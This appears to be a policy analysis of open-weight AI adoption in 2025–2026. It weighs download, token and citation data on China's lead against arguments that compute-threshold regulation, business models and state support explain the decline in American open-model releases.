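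Derivative counts are harder to inflate by accident than download counts, because somebody has to make and upload each derivative. But the counts rely on tags that uploaders supply, and a derivative may have no users. The case for a Chinese lead rests on downloads, derivatives and other measures all moving the same way. Lambert and Brand also report that the usage data they could find correlate strongly with downloads.

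### Evidence from outside Hugging Face

OpenRouter is an American service that passes requests to many companies' models. It measures use in tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes, so its figures reflect work that models actually did. Lambert and Brand obtained its figures for the ten most used open models in each month. Chinese models' share of those tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026.

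Individual companies' shares changed sharply within months. Meta's fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, meaning no Llama model was left in the top ten. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 had 75.6% in June 2025, but the company's share was down to 31.1% by January 2026. Xiaomi, better known for phones, released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025 and had 27.2% a month later. Customers of a service like this can switch models by changing a line of code, so a lead there is weak evidence of loyalty.

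Longpre and colleagues decided not to use OpenRouter's data because they thought its range of models and customers too limited, and its figures skewed towards models that people can't easily get through an API elsewhere. Two committees of the US House of Representatives had the opposite worry in a November 2026 report, which Uren (2026) describes in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*. They found that 60% of the tokens American customers requested through OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, mostly Chinese, and warned that such data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models because companies can run them privately. For example, the company behind the Cursor coding tool built its own model on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Nobody seems to know which bias is larger.

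Scientific papers provide a check that doesn't rely on download counts or router traffic. For *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million full-text articles for the names of language models, then trained classifiers to separate papers that used a model in the research from those that only mentioned one or used a chatbot to polish the prose. This left 157,446 papers that used a model in the research, published between January 2023 and June 2026.

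Dunivin treats papers that use a single family of models as the best evidence of which models researchers choose, because studies that compare many models tend to include all the famous ones. In the first half of 2026, Qwen appeared in 22% of the single-family papers, Llama in 8.6% (down from 12% in 2025), DeepSeek in 3% and Mistral in 0.8%. Chinese models made up about 60% of open-weight use in these papers. Among papers that compared several families, the proportion that included Llama fell from 58.7% in 2024 to 41.3% in 2026, while the proportion that included Qwen reached 62.1%, close to the 64.6% for OpenAI's GPT models.

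Dunivin then split the single-family papers by where their first and last authors worked. After he adjusted for date and research field, papers from Chinese institutions had a 37.1% chance of using a Chinese open-weight model in 2026. Papers with no visible link to China had a 9.2% chance, up from 0.3% in 2023. For open-weight models from outside China, the two groups' chances were 15% and 18.5%, respectively.

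Researchers without a link to China chose non-Chinese open models twice as often as Chinese ones. Hugging Face also finds that people mostly use models from their own region. Some of China's worldwide lead therefore comes from the many Chinese developers who use Chinese models, and more American releases probably would not have persuaded many of them to switch.

Dunivin could find an author's country for only about 40% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen, and the data probably lag behind current practice because papers appear months after their authors choose a model. Still, the study is the only evidence here that separates users inside China from users outside it, and it makes the Chinese lead look less complete than the download totals do.

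Consumers still use American AI far more than Chinese AI. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup*, a summary of a December 2026 CNBC story, cites an analysis by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. American models received more than 90% of the traffic to American and Chinese AI websites in August 2025, just after China took the lead in total open-model downloads. They still had 81% of app downloads in the third quarter of 2026. Consumers mostly use finished products built on closed models, while China's lead is among developers choosing a model to build with.

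### The American open models that did well

Raw totals favour small models and old ones, so a large new model can do very well and barely register. Lambert and Brand devised the Relative Adoption Metric (RAM) to correct for this. They sort models into seven classes by number of weights and compare each one with others in its class at the same age, at seven points from a week to a year after release:

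RAM = the model's downloads after *t* days ÷ the downloads of the tenth-ranked model in its class after *t* days

A score above 1 means the model is ahead of the tenth-ranked model at the same age. The score is based on tenth place instead of an average because one extremely successful model can raise the average about tenfold.

Two American models stand out. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its first open-weight language model in almost six years. It scored 19.2 after a week and 20.3 after 180 days, by which time people had downloaded it 21.5 million times. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored 17 after a week, 19.4 after two and 11 after 60 days. Several prominent Chinese models scored much lower. DeepSeek V3.2 stayed between 0.4 and 0.6 for its first 90 days, and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 never got above 0.7.

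The scores slightly favor the American models, because their size class had weaker competition. Dividing downloads by scores shows that a model of 100 to 250 billion weights needed about 22,000 downloads in its first week to match tenth place, while a larger one needed about 61,000. Z.ai's GLM-5, in the largest class, scored 7.4 with 8.1 million downloads after 90 days, but would have scored about 17 with the same downloads in gpt-oss-120b's class. Even so, gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads by late May 2026, against 4.4 million for the nearest Qwen model of its size.

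American models had the most downloads in four of the seven size classes at that date, two of them Llama models from 2024. This supports the last step of the deterrence claim, that Chinese models fill the place of missing American ones. Many developers adopted strong American open models when they were available, so it is reasonable to think that more such releases would have won more users. The download counts don't show why there weren't more. But Nvidia, IBM, the Allen Institute for AI and the other newer American entrants together had only about 56 million downloads by March 2026, around 6% of Qwen's total.

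### Into late 2026

China's lead has widened since then. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reported more than 3 billion downloads of Alibaba's open models in six months, against 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta so far that year. Alibaba's figure is about 500 million a month, more than three times what Lambert and Brand counted for Qwen in February. The difference probably reflects both real growth and a count that includes more kinds of model.

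Counts of Qwen derivatives also depend on who is counting. Hugging Face counted 113,000 in March 2026, or more than 200,000 if it included every model with a Qwen tag. By August its count was 151,448, according to its summer report, quoted by Constellation Research. That was 2.6 times Meta's total and nearly twice Google's 82,506. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 the same month. Hugging Face's count was growing by around 200 a day, which fits the figure of more than 170,000 in its autumn report, published on 30 November. *Hugging Face报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives this figure and adds that Chinese models hold most of the places among Hugging Face's most popular open models.

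On OpenRouter, Chinese companies had 73% of tokens in the latest week tracked as of 3 December and American companies had 19%, according to UA.News. That figure apparently includes closed models, so it is not comparable with Lambert and Brand's 72.7%. Token share is also a poor guide to revenue. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 cost $4.40 per million tokens of output, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost $50. If all Chinese tokens sold at the first price and all American tokens at the second, American companies would collect about three-quarters of the combined revenue. Most American models are cheaper than Fable 5, so their true share is probably lower.

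Among open models with more than 100 billion weights, counts by uploader now overstate how much American companies contribute. According to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, the largest new Chinese open model in each of the first seven months of 2026 had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion weights. No original American open model reached 130 billion in five of those months. In the other two, Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 561 billion, and the start-up Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, with 952 billion. Most of the American releases above 100 billion were fine-tuned, quantized or converted versions of Chinese models. Counts by uploader include these as American models.

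The strongest open models in the autumn tests were also Chinese. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 each solved 69% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a test of software engineering. GLM-5.2 beat Claude Fable 5 at designing web pages from a single request, though this narrow test is weak evidence of ability on harder work. 凤凰网 reports that leading open models take two to five months to match the best closed ones on a broader set of benchmarks. The research institute Epoch AI puts the average delay at about three months on its own index. The best closed models are American, so the United States still leads in AI overall despite losing its lead in open-weight models.

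## The case that the rules deter American open releases

Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) state the deterrence claim unusually directly in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, written for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. They argue that after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, politicians, academics and some AI companies treated open models as uniquely dangerous. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing regime, and California's legislature took up SB 1047. Ramaswamy and Perault ask why a developer would choose an open release with "additional regulatory risk" when a proprietary release did not carry it. They think this uncertainty "likely cast a shadow" over open development, which "played a role" in China's lead.

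They claim the rules are only part of the cause, which makes the view easier to defend. Others who hold it stress different parts of the argument. Together they describe or imply five mechanisms, any of which could work without the others.

### A free release earns nothing to pay for compliance

Compliance costs burden a company that gives its weights away more than one that charges for access, which can recover the cost of lawyers, evaluators and reports from its customers. Castro wrote *The EU's AI Act Creates Regulatory Complexity for Open-Source AI* for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, soon after the EU agreed on the Act's text. He worried most about projects that no single company backs, arguing that complex rules might make it harder for scattered volunteers to bring open-source AI to Europe. He also called 10^25 FLOP "an arbitrary threshold not based on any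 specific known risk". According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, think safety rules could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models.

The usual reply is that compliance costs little compared with training. A rough calculation supports this for the largest models, but less well for models near the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A chip like Nvidia's H100 performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so reaching that threshold takes about 7 million chip-hours, or $14 million at $2 an hour. Ten evaluation specialists at $300,000 a year each would add $3 million, about a fifth of that. At California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the same team would add about 2%. Counting researchers' salaries and failed experiments in the cost of the model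 would shrink both shares.

But a company deciding whether to publish a model has already paid for training. It will compare the cost of compliance with the value of an open release, which may be little more than goodwill, and not with the cost of training.

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, built a game that helps here. A developer picks a degree of openness, ω, between 0 (closed) and 1 (fully open), and another firm then fine-tunes the model. The developer's payoff is:

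(εω + δ(1 − ω)) × final performance − release cost − hosting cost − p

Here ε is the value of the reputation that openness brings, δ is the developer's share of the revenue from a closed model, and p is the cost of regulation. The developer pays p only if the model does not meet the law's open-source standard. An exemption like the AI Act's therefore rewards openness, and a high enough p can lead a developer to open a model it would otherwise have kept closed.

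Above 10^25 FLOP the Act withdraws the exemption, so developers pay the compliance cost p for open and closed releases alike. Qiu and colleagues don't model that case, but the extension is simple. Subtracting the same p from the value of each kind of release doesn't change which is worth more, so the cost never turns an open release into a closed one. It can stop a release that was worth less than p to the developer, and since free models usually bring in less than paid ones, most of the releases it stops will be open. A company that already sells the same model in Europe has paid most of p, and publishing the weights adds only the costs specific to an open release.

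The mechanism therefore mainly threatens developers who only give models away, and open models that a company makes as a sideline. Lawmakers can shield the poorer developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* lists a threshold based on development cost as one way to restrict rules to capital-intensive models, and SB 53's revenue test has a similar effect. The AI Act has no such test, so a start-up that trains an open model just above 10^25 FLOP has the full set of duties, with some relief on the level of detail required. The argument is strongest for this kind of developer.

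### Answering for copies that nobody can recall

Liability for other people's misuse could cost a developer far more than paperwork. According to Reason's *California's AI Bill Threatens To Derail Open-Source Innovation*, SB 1047 would have discouraged open releases by holding developers liable for harmful modifications and for misuse by criminals. Ramaswamy and Perault say the bill required developers to monitor and control downstream uses. That overstates the final text, which required reasonable care, but the worry is sound. Because nobody can recall published weights, a developer could be held liable for as long as anyone kept a copy.

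The EU's legislators accepted the factual part of this argument. In the Act's preamble, which Castro reprints, they warned that measures to ensure compliance "may be more difficult to implement" after an open release, which is one reason they asked developers to notify the Commission early.

The best reply is that SB 1047 never became law, and the laws in force mostly don't impose this kind of liability. Castro himself concluded that compliance would be no different for a single company releasing an open model than for one releasing a proprietary model. But he wrote before the Code of Practice existed, and its requirement for safeguards that survive fine-tuning gives the mechanism some force in Europe.

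In 2026 GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs asked for changes to a different California law, the AI Transparency Act. A proposed amendment contained duties to revoke licences. These conflict directly with open-source licences, which are perpetual and irrevocable by design so that people can safely build on the software. The conflict was specific enough for the coalition to ask for a targeted fix. Training compute does not trigger the duty to revoke, so the example supports the argument that recall duties suit open models badly, but it isn't evidence for or against compute thresholds.

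### Rules that deter before they apply

Companies plan large training runs many months ahead, so a rule can influence a release before it applies, or even if it never passes. Ramaswamy and Perault's account depends on this, because the licensing proposals and SB 1047 failed, and the Biden administration's review of open weights ended with advice to monitor open models and not restrict them. If these efforts deterred anyone, it was because companies thought restrictions might follow.

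Meta, then the leading American publisher of open weights, made uncertainty a central complaint about the EU. On 18 July 2025, two weeks before the Act's duties for these models began to apply, its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, announced on LinkedIn that the company would not sign the Code of Practice. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) quotes him: "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". He objected to "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and to measures that he said went far beyond the Act. Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* also reports his warning that this overreach would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe" and stunt European companies that wanted to build on them.

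Kaplan did not mention open models in these remarks. His complaint would apply equally to closed models, and he predicted damage to Europe, not to America's position against China. His statement is good evidence that Meta disliked the Code, but not that the Code changed any decision about publishing weights.

Ramaswamy and Perault's own chronology is a further problem for the deterrence argument. They think the mood began to improve in 2024, when the US telecommunications agency, the NTIA, reported on the benefits of open weights and recommended against restricting them. The Trump administration then endorsed open models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. If fear of regulation had been holding developers back, American open releases should have increased after that, allowing a year or so to finish new projects. A defender can fairly reply that models nobody started in 2023 were still missing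 in 2025, even though the government had become more supportive by then.

Federal signals to open-weight developers have become friendlier still. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary review of advanced models before release. Arab48's *زوكربيرغ يدعو لتخفيف قيود الذكاء الاصطناعي لمنافسة الصين* (2026) cites two unnamed people who said the administration had promised in August not to apply the tests to open-weight models. In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of foreign ones, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. American developers who fear rules aimed specifically at open weights now have more reason to worry about the three frontier AI bills, or about the EU, than about the White House.

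Anticipated rules can also be blamed for a slowdown in releases at almost any date, because someone has nearly always been proposing a rule since 2023. The argument can be tested only when its proponents specify which rule deterred which release.

### The easiest product for a large company to drop

A large company has stronger reasons to finish a model it sells than one it gives away, so when lawyers raise a problem with both, it drops the free one first. In Qiu and colleagues' formal model, a company that gives up an open release loses only ε, its gain in reputation, and keeps δ from its closed products.

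The closest thing to a documented case dates from July 2024, when Meta told reporters it would release an upcoming version of Llama that could work with images, audio and video as well as text, but not in the EU. It blamed unpredictable European regulation, according to Irish Examiner's *Meta blames 'unpredictable' regulators*. Engadget's *Meta will withhold multimodal AI models from the EU amid regulatory uncertainty* reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that companies were responsible for making their services comply with EU law.

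Axios' *Scoop* (2024) attributed Meta's decision to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, and specifically to doubts about training on European users' data. Meta had planned to train on its users' public posts, but had stopped doing so in the EU after data protection regulators objected. The obstacle was not a compute threshold, which would have been more likely to block the larger, text-only Llama 3 that Meta still meant to release there.

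Meta later signed an open letter asking the EU for consistent AI rules. Scott Wallsten, president of the Technology Policy Institute, found it vague. He told GZERO Media, in *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws*, that the signatories called regulation inconsistent but did not say they opposed it, and the letter again hinted that the real target was the GDPR. The episode does show that a large company will withhold an open model from a whole market over legal risk. People in the United States could still download the model, but its Chinese competitors had one fewer American rival in the EU.

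No American developer appears to have named an open-weight release that it cancelled because of a compute threshold. The deterrence argument also assumes that companies drop open releases easily, and if they do, a modest commercial reason would stop a release just as a legal one would. Griffin and Wagner report in *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI* that Meta shifted over the past year or so towards models it could keep proprietary and charge for. Qiu and colleagues also find that developers with strong base models generally prefer to keep them closed even when regulation costs nothing, because customers will pay for those models without anyone else improving them.

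### Small open models lose their teachers

Frontier rules could affect small open models even though these fall far below the thresholds. Small models account for a large share of open-model downloads, and developers can train them by distilling larger models. If a threshold kept large American models private, smaller developers would lose them as teacher models.

An open-weight teacher has advantages over a closed one. A developer can query it without paying the owner for every answer, and its licence may explicitly allow training on its outputs. The developer can also use the weights to see the probability the teacher gives to every possible next fragment of text, which contains much more information than the finished answer. If the best open teacher is Chinese, small American models will be trained on its outputs, and their makers will probably become used to building on Chinese models.

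People who defend open weights have usually defended distillation against restrictions on the technique itself. The Trump administration has promised to crack down on Chinese companies that distil American models, and the signatories of the letter on Microsoft's website ask it to pursue unlawful extraction without sweeping limits on distillation. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) quotes Meta's chief executive defending the principle "that you can learn from anything you can observe". Neither the signatories nor Zuckerberg blames compute thresholds for a shortage of teacher models.

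A company that keeps its large model private can still use it to train smaller models for open release. Meta did this in August 2026 when it released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model small enough for a personal computer that it had developed partly from its closed Muse Spark, according to The Standard's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China*. A threshold that discouraged Meta from publishing Spark would not have stopped it from publishing Glimmer. The loss would therefore fall on universities and start-ups that have no large model of their own. They could still train smaller models from other American ones, such as gpt-oss-120b, but if the strongest open models are Chinese, having to choose between a weaker American model and a stronger Chinese one is a real disadvantage.

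### What the July 2026 letters opposed

Two industry letters in July 2026 brought the argument about open weights to wide attention. The immediate issue was whether Washington would cut Americans off from Chinese models, not rules like the AI Act. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and it competed seriously with American frontier models on benchmarks and price. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build it.

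The Little Tech Association, a new group of start-ups, sent the first letter to the administration the same day. Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator, signed it with 178 other founders and companies. They argued that cutting off foreign models would "function as a tax on intelligence", as quoted by the Atlantic Council, and cited a survey in which nearly half the founders who replied used open-weight models to power their products. Constantin's *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (2026) reports that they asked for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban. Suhail Doshi, a member of the association, predicted that a ban would close hundreds of companies at once. A ban may never have been likely, since Herald Business' *US startups push back against Trump on Chinese AI ban* cites Politico's report that senior officials discussed the issue but did not seriously consider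 an outright ban.

Exame's *'Imposto sobre IA': startups pressionam Trump contra restrições sobre modelos da China* (2026) describes the first principle of the start-ups' letter, that American developers should be free to publish weights unless the government shows that publication itself creates a material risk and that narrower safeguards would not be enough. The MONITOR Act would reverse that burden of proof for advanced models by requiring official approval before every release, but a disclosure law like SB 53 would not reverse it. The start-ups also accepted stricter requirements for models controlled by foreign adversaries and used in government systems and critical infrastructure.

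Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the second letter on X on 24 July. Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 signatories that day, including Microsoft and Palantir. The signatories opposed "premature restrictions" and a prohibition on open weights. They asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power and to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools. They did not mention compute thresholds, the AI Act or any state law. "Premature restrictions" could cover all three, but the phrase is also vague enough for companies with very different interests to sign. Google signed, and OpenAI joined after the first version, as Fortune (2026) reports.

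Anthropic did not sign. Three days later, it replied that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called for action against industrial-scale distillation, according to Willison (2026), *Open letters about AI development*. Newcomer reports that Sacks denounced the "weaponization of regulatory uncertainty". He said this in the quarrel over Chinese models, though it sounds like the claim that the rules deter American open releases.

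The start-ups wrote mainly as users of open models, but the deterrence claim is about developers. A ban on Chinese models would have raised the start-ups' costs, but also protected American open-weight developers from their strongest competitors in the US market. The letters are therefore strong evidence that American companies depend on Chinese weights, but they do little to explain why there aren't more American ones.

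### What the claim predicts

If the thresholds deter American developers, the most obvious sign should be a shortage of large American open models. Developers would keep releasing the weights of small models but withhold those of models trained with more than 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, starting around the time the relevant rule became likely. Companies also withhold their best models for commercial reasons, but then the cutoff should depend on how a model compares with its rivals. It would rise as the frontier advances, whereas a legal threshold stays fixed until someone amends it.

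If the rules deter open releases, we would also expect some developers to stop training just below 10^25 FLOP. Economists look for the same pattern in tax records, where people cluster just below an income at which their tax bill jumps. A cluster of American open models around 9 × 10^24 FLOP, with a gap just above 10^25, would be hard to explain without the law. Scarce chips could keep many models below 10^25 FLOP, but they would not leave a gap immediately above it.

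Developers could also avoid a rule through timing or geography. Models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have two extra years to comply, so if developers were avoiding the rule, releases should have risen before that date and fallen afterwards, with perhaps a smaller rise before California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. Others might publish under licences that exclude Europe. Everyone else could still download those models, so this could explain lost ground in Europe but hardly a worldwide Chinese lead. Llama 4's European exclusion is a poor example because the exclusion doesn't depend on training compute.

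If the rules deterred American open releases, developers would probably say so, since regulation is a convenient thing to blame, as Meta did in 2024. Silence about the rules' thresholds is therefore stronger evidence against the claim than a general complaint about over-regulation is for it. A persuasive statement would name the model, the rule and the duty that led the developer not to release the weights, and would preferably come from a company that had no plans to sell the same model.

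## The case that business, strategy and other policies explain the shift

Most American companies that train a leading model plan to sell access to it, which is reason enough to keep the weights private. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, argues that the United States staked its AI leadership on frontier models and could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. On this account, fear of regulation isn't needed to explain the shift, because American companies closed their best models to make money, Chinese companies opened theirs because they were behind, and customers chose models that were cheap and easy to control.

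### What an American lab gives up by publishing

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep the weights of their best models private and sell controlled access (Nolan 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). Publishing a model's weights would ruin this business for that model. Any company with servers can host a public model, from Amazon and Microsoft to specialists such as Together AI (Manhattan Institute, *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*). Competition among hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing, which leaves little to pay for training.

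Anthropic charged $50 per million tokens of output for Fable 5. If serving those tokens cost $10, which is a guess, publishing the weights would let other hosts sell the same output for a little over $10. A company selling a trillion tokens a month could then lose up to $40 million a month. Ten evaluation specialists cost about $3 million a year. For a lab with a popular paid model, the lost sales would far exceed the cost of staff to comply with the AI Act, but not a fine of 3% of turnover.

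Publishing a model also lets competitors distil it, which means training their own models on its outputs. Yusuf Mahmood told the House select committee on China in written testimony that Google, Anthropic and xAI had accused Chinese companies of creating fraudulent accounts and querying American models in bulk to collect training data. OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for help against this, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). A lab can cut off a suspicious API customer, but not someone who has the weights. The Manhattan Institute thinks fear of distillation is part of why leading labs don't publish even their older models.

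A lab can still publish an open model weaker than the ones it sells. OpenAI released gpt-oss two days before it launched GPT-5, a stronger, closed model.

### Meta's turn from Llama to Muse Spark

Meta had less to lose than its rivals from releasing open weights because it earns its money from advertising. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* puts that revenue at $59.36 billion in the second quarter of 2026. After Meta launched Llama in February 2023, open weights gave it influence over what outside developers built, though its rivals earned more by selling access to their models. No company did more for American open weights, so any explanation of the American decline has to account for Meta's change of course.

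The shift began with Meta's release of two Llama 4 models in April 2025, which critics widely dismissed (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). Meta later admitted that it had advertised benchmark scores from specialised versions it never released, and that the version people could download did worse.

Meta announced a third model, Llama 4 Behemoth, at the same time. It had about two trillion weights and was still in training. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that Meta had postponed its release because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. In July the New York Times reported that leaders of Meta's new AI lab had discussed abandoning it and building a closed model instead. Meta never released Behemoth.

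Behemoth, a very large American open model, disappeared just before the AI Act's duties began, but this is weaker evidence of deterrence than it first appears, because the Act gave Meta a reason to release the model sooner. Had Meta published it before 2 August 2025, it would have had two more years to comply, as it has for the other Llama 4 models. That would only have postponed the duties, but a company worried mainly about the Act would surely have wanted the extra time. Meta let the date pass, and press reports say the model was not good enough.

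In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its co-founder Alexandr Wang to run a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. On 30 July Mark Zuckerberg wrote in a memo that superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people, would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025).

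Zuckerberg played down the change when he spoke to investors the same day, Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* reports. He told them Meta had never published everything and gave a commercial reason for being selective. Some models had become too big for most people to run, he said, so publishing them might mainly help competitors.

Zuckerberg cited safety and competition when he explained why Meta might publish less, even though the company was willing to criticise regulators. Joel Kaplan had denounced the EU's Code of Practice twelve days earlier.

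Meta launched Muse Spark, its new lab's first model, on 8 April 2026 and kept it closed. People could use it in Meta's own apps, and a few partners got early access through an API. Kahn notes that this made it even more proprietary than the models Meta's rivals sell. Meta described Spark as small and fast by design and hoped to open later versions. It also claimed that its new methods matched the larger published Llama 4 model with less than a tenth of the compute. If true, this makes it easier to build a good model below a legal compute threshold. Kahn's account of the launch contains no complaint from Meta about regulation.

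Meta spent $31.08 billion on capital projects in the second quarter of 2026 and had $784 million of free cash flow left, according to PPC Land. These figures fit well with Griffin and Wagner's account of a shift towards models Meta could charge for. Meta has since returned to open weights and promised to publish Muse Spark 1.2. Nolan suggests business motives for that too, including regaining momentum and standing apart from closed rivals.

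### Why Chinese companies give weights away

A company loses little by giving its model away if few foreigners would pay for a closed one. According to *Two Loops* (2026), a report by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, most Chinese labs publish their weights and charge far less than foreign competitors for their best products. The commission, which advises Congress, thinks this starts a cycle in which wide use leads to improvements that attract more users. It also expects cheap open models to spread through Chinese factories, logistics networks and robots, which then generate real-world data.

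Openness also suits a company that is short of chips. American export controls limit the computing hardware Chinese labs can buy, and a lab that serves its own model needs more hardware as it gains customers. When a lab publishes the weights, its users and the hosting companies supply the hardware. The lab can have users worldwide without the data centres to serve them, but it gives up most of the revenue.

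Lack of trust is the other obstacle. Foreign customers who would never send their data to a server in China may still run a Chinese model on their own machines, even if they worry about biases or hidden flaws in it.

Alibaba had an extra reason because it sells cloud computing, and people who build on Qwen may rent its servers. It also offered much more choice than Meta. Its Qwen3 release of April 2025 came in eight sizes, from 0.6 billion weights to 235 billion. Meta's two Llama 4 downloads, released the same month, had 109 billion and 400 billion. A developer with an ordinary laptop could run several of the Qwen3 models but neither of Meta's. Over the next five months, Alibaba added a large coding model and an 80-billion-weight model, among others, while Meta released no new Llama.

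Licences also made Chinese models easier to adopt. According to the Manhattan Institute, 81% of Chinese releases with more than 20 billion weights carry the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, against 29% of American ones. Company lawyers know those licences and can approve them quickly, but they have to read Meta's.

The Chinese government has encouraged all this, though it is hard to say how much that mattered. Kyle Chan, testifying to the same House committee as Mahmood, said Beijing's goal was to spread AI through manufacturing, health care, education and government, and cheap open models serve that goal well. In a November report written with the select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) notes that China's State Council has ordered the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The two committees add that state investment funds, state-owned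 shareholders and subsidised computing help leading developers survive heavy losses. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, sees a familiar Chinese method of using state money to kill off competition, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping urged a Shanghai conference in July 2026 to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". DeepSeek V3 had put China ahead some 19 months earlier, so the speech can't explain how the lead began. Subsidies are a more plausible cause, since a lab that can afford to lose money doesn't have to charge for its model. But Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes a wide range of companies with different commercial plans and uncertain long-term viability, which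 looks more like a government helping companies do what they already wanted to do than a campaign run from Beijing.

If Chinese companies publish weights because they are behind, they should publish less as they catch up. There are some signs of this. The House committees report that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Beijing was weighing export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. In mid-November 2026 Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*.

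Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed is weaker evidence of a change than it seems, because it also kept Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max closed. Since early 2025 the company has sold its best model and given away the rest, much as OpenAI does. But Alibaba has given away more models than OpenAI, and they have been better relative to other open models.

### What American customers told Congress

The House committees wanted to know why American companies were using Chinese models. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, in April 2026, and to the delivery company DoorDash in July. The committees collected documents, written answers and briefings. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) notes that the committees call the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive", and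 three technology companies can't represent the whole economy.

Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American servers. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) quotes Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, calling Qwen "fast and cheap". According to Uren, Airbnb told the House committees that proprietary models offered it "limited flexibility" and open-weight ones "full flexibility". However, the company told Reuters that its AI work ran "overwhelmingly" on models of American origin (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*).

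By DoorDash's own account, six or more Chinese companies had made models that its engineers downloaded or tested. The company used 25 families of Chinese models for work that cost at least $5,000 in computing each. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid any Chinese developer, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but it could switch most of the others almost immediately.

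Anysphere's case is the most awkward for anyone who wants Americans to lead in open weights. The company built Composer 2, its flagship coding model, on Kimi K2.5 and advertised performance comparable to the best closed models at a fraction of the cost. The public learned of Kimi's role only after an independent developer identified it. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Anysphere has since told the committees it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, bought Anysphere in August, which gives the company a new alternative.

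All three companies said they chose models by performance, cost, latency and flexibility. The committees found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through an API as Chinese ones. That figure is extreme and excludes the cost for companies that run the models themselves. In a milder comparison from the R Street Institute, GLM-5.2 came within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the price.

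Price and flexibility explain why these companies wanted open-weight models, but not why they chose Chinese ones. An American open model of equal quality would cost about as much to run on the same servers, users could adapt it just as freely, and using it would not draw letters from Congress. The committees found too few good American open models. In the most recent independent ranking they looked at, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models.

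The committees' five findings cover hidden use, cost and performance, distillation, Chinese strategy and security risk, and the committees did not blame compute thresholds in any of them. This is some evidence against the deterrence claim, since the two Republican chairmen had no obvious reason to spare European regulators or California. But they questioned companies that use open models, not those that decide whether to publish them, so the deterrence claim could still be right about supply.

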